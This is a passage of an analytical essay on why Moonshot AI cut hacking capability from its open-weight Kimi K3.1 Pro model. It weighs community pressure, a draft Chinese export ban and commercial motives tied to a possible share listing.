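Community pressure is the weakest explanation. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the same two commercial conditions as K3's licence. Hugging Face's policy doesn't require developers to limit a general-purpose model's hacking ability. The best-known criticism of K3 came from two government institutes and a security company.

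Government action fits the dates better, but not perfectly. China published its draft export ban eight days before Moonshot announced the model, so Moonshot must have started filtering before the draft came out, perhaps in response to the officials' consultations with major companies. K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion weights, is also above the draft's size threshold. Inc. Russia says it is unknown whether the registration rule already in force covered the release.

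Moonshot had commercial reasons as well. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company had recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and might list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. A large attack that investigators traced to a Kimi model would badly hurt the listing plan. The draft controls did not cover online access, so a company worried only about exports could have kept the stronger version for its own service. Moonshot used the filtered model there too, which suggests that exports were not its only concern, although running a single version may have been cheaper.

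Moonshot therefore most likely chose to make the change because it expected government action. No rule in force is known to have required the change, and Moonshot decided for itself how much ability to remove. But it had released K3 three months earlier without any reported limit of this kind, when the commercial case for caution was much the same, so the government's growing concern probably played a part. Moonshot could help settle this by disclosing when it began removing the data.
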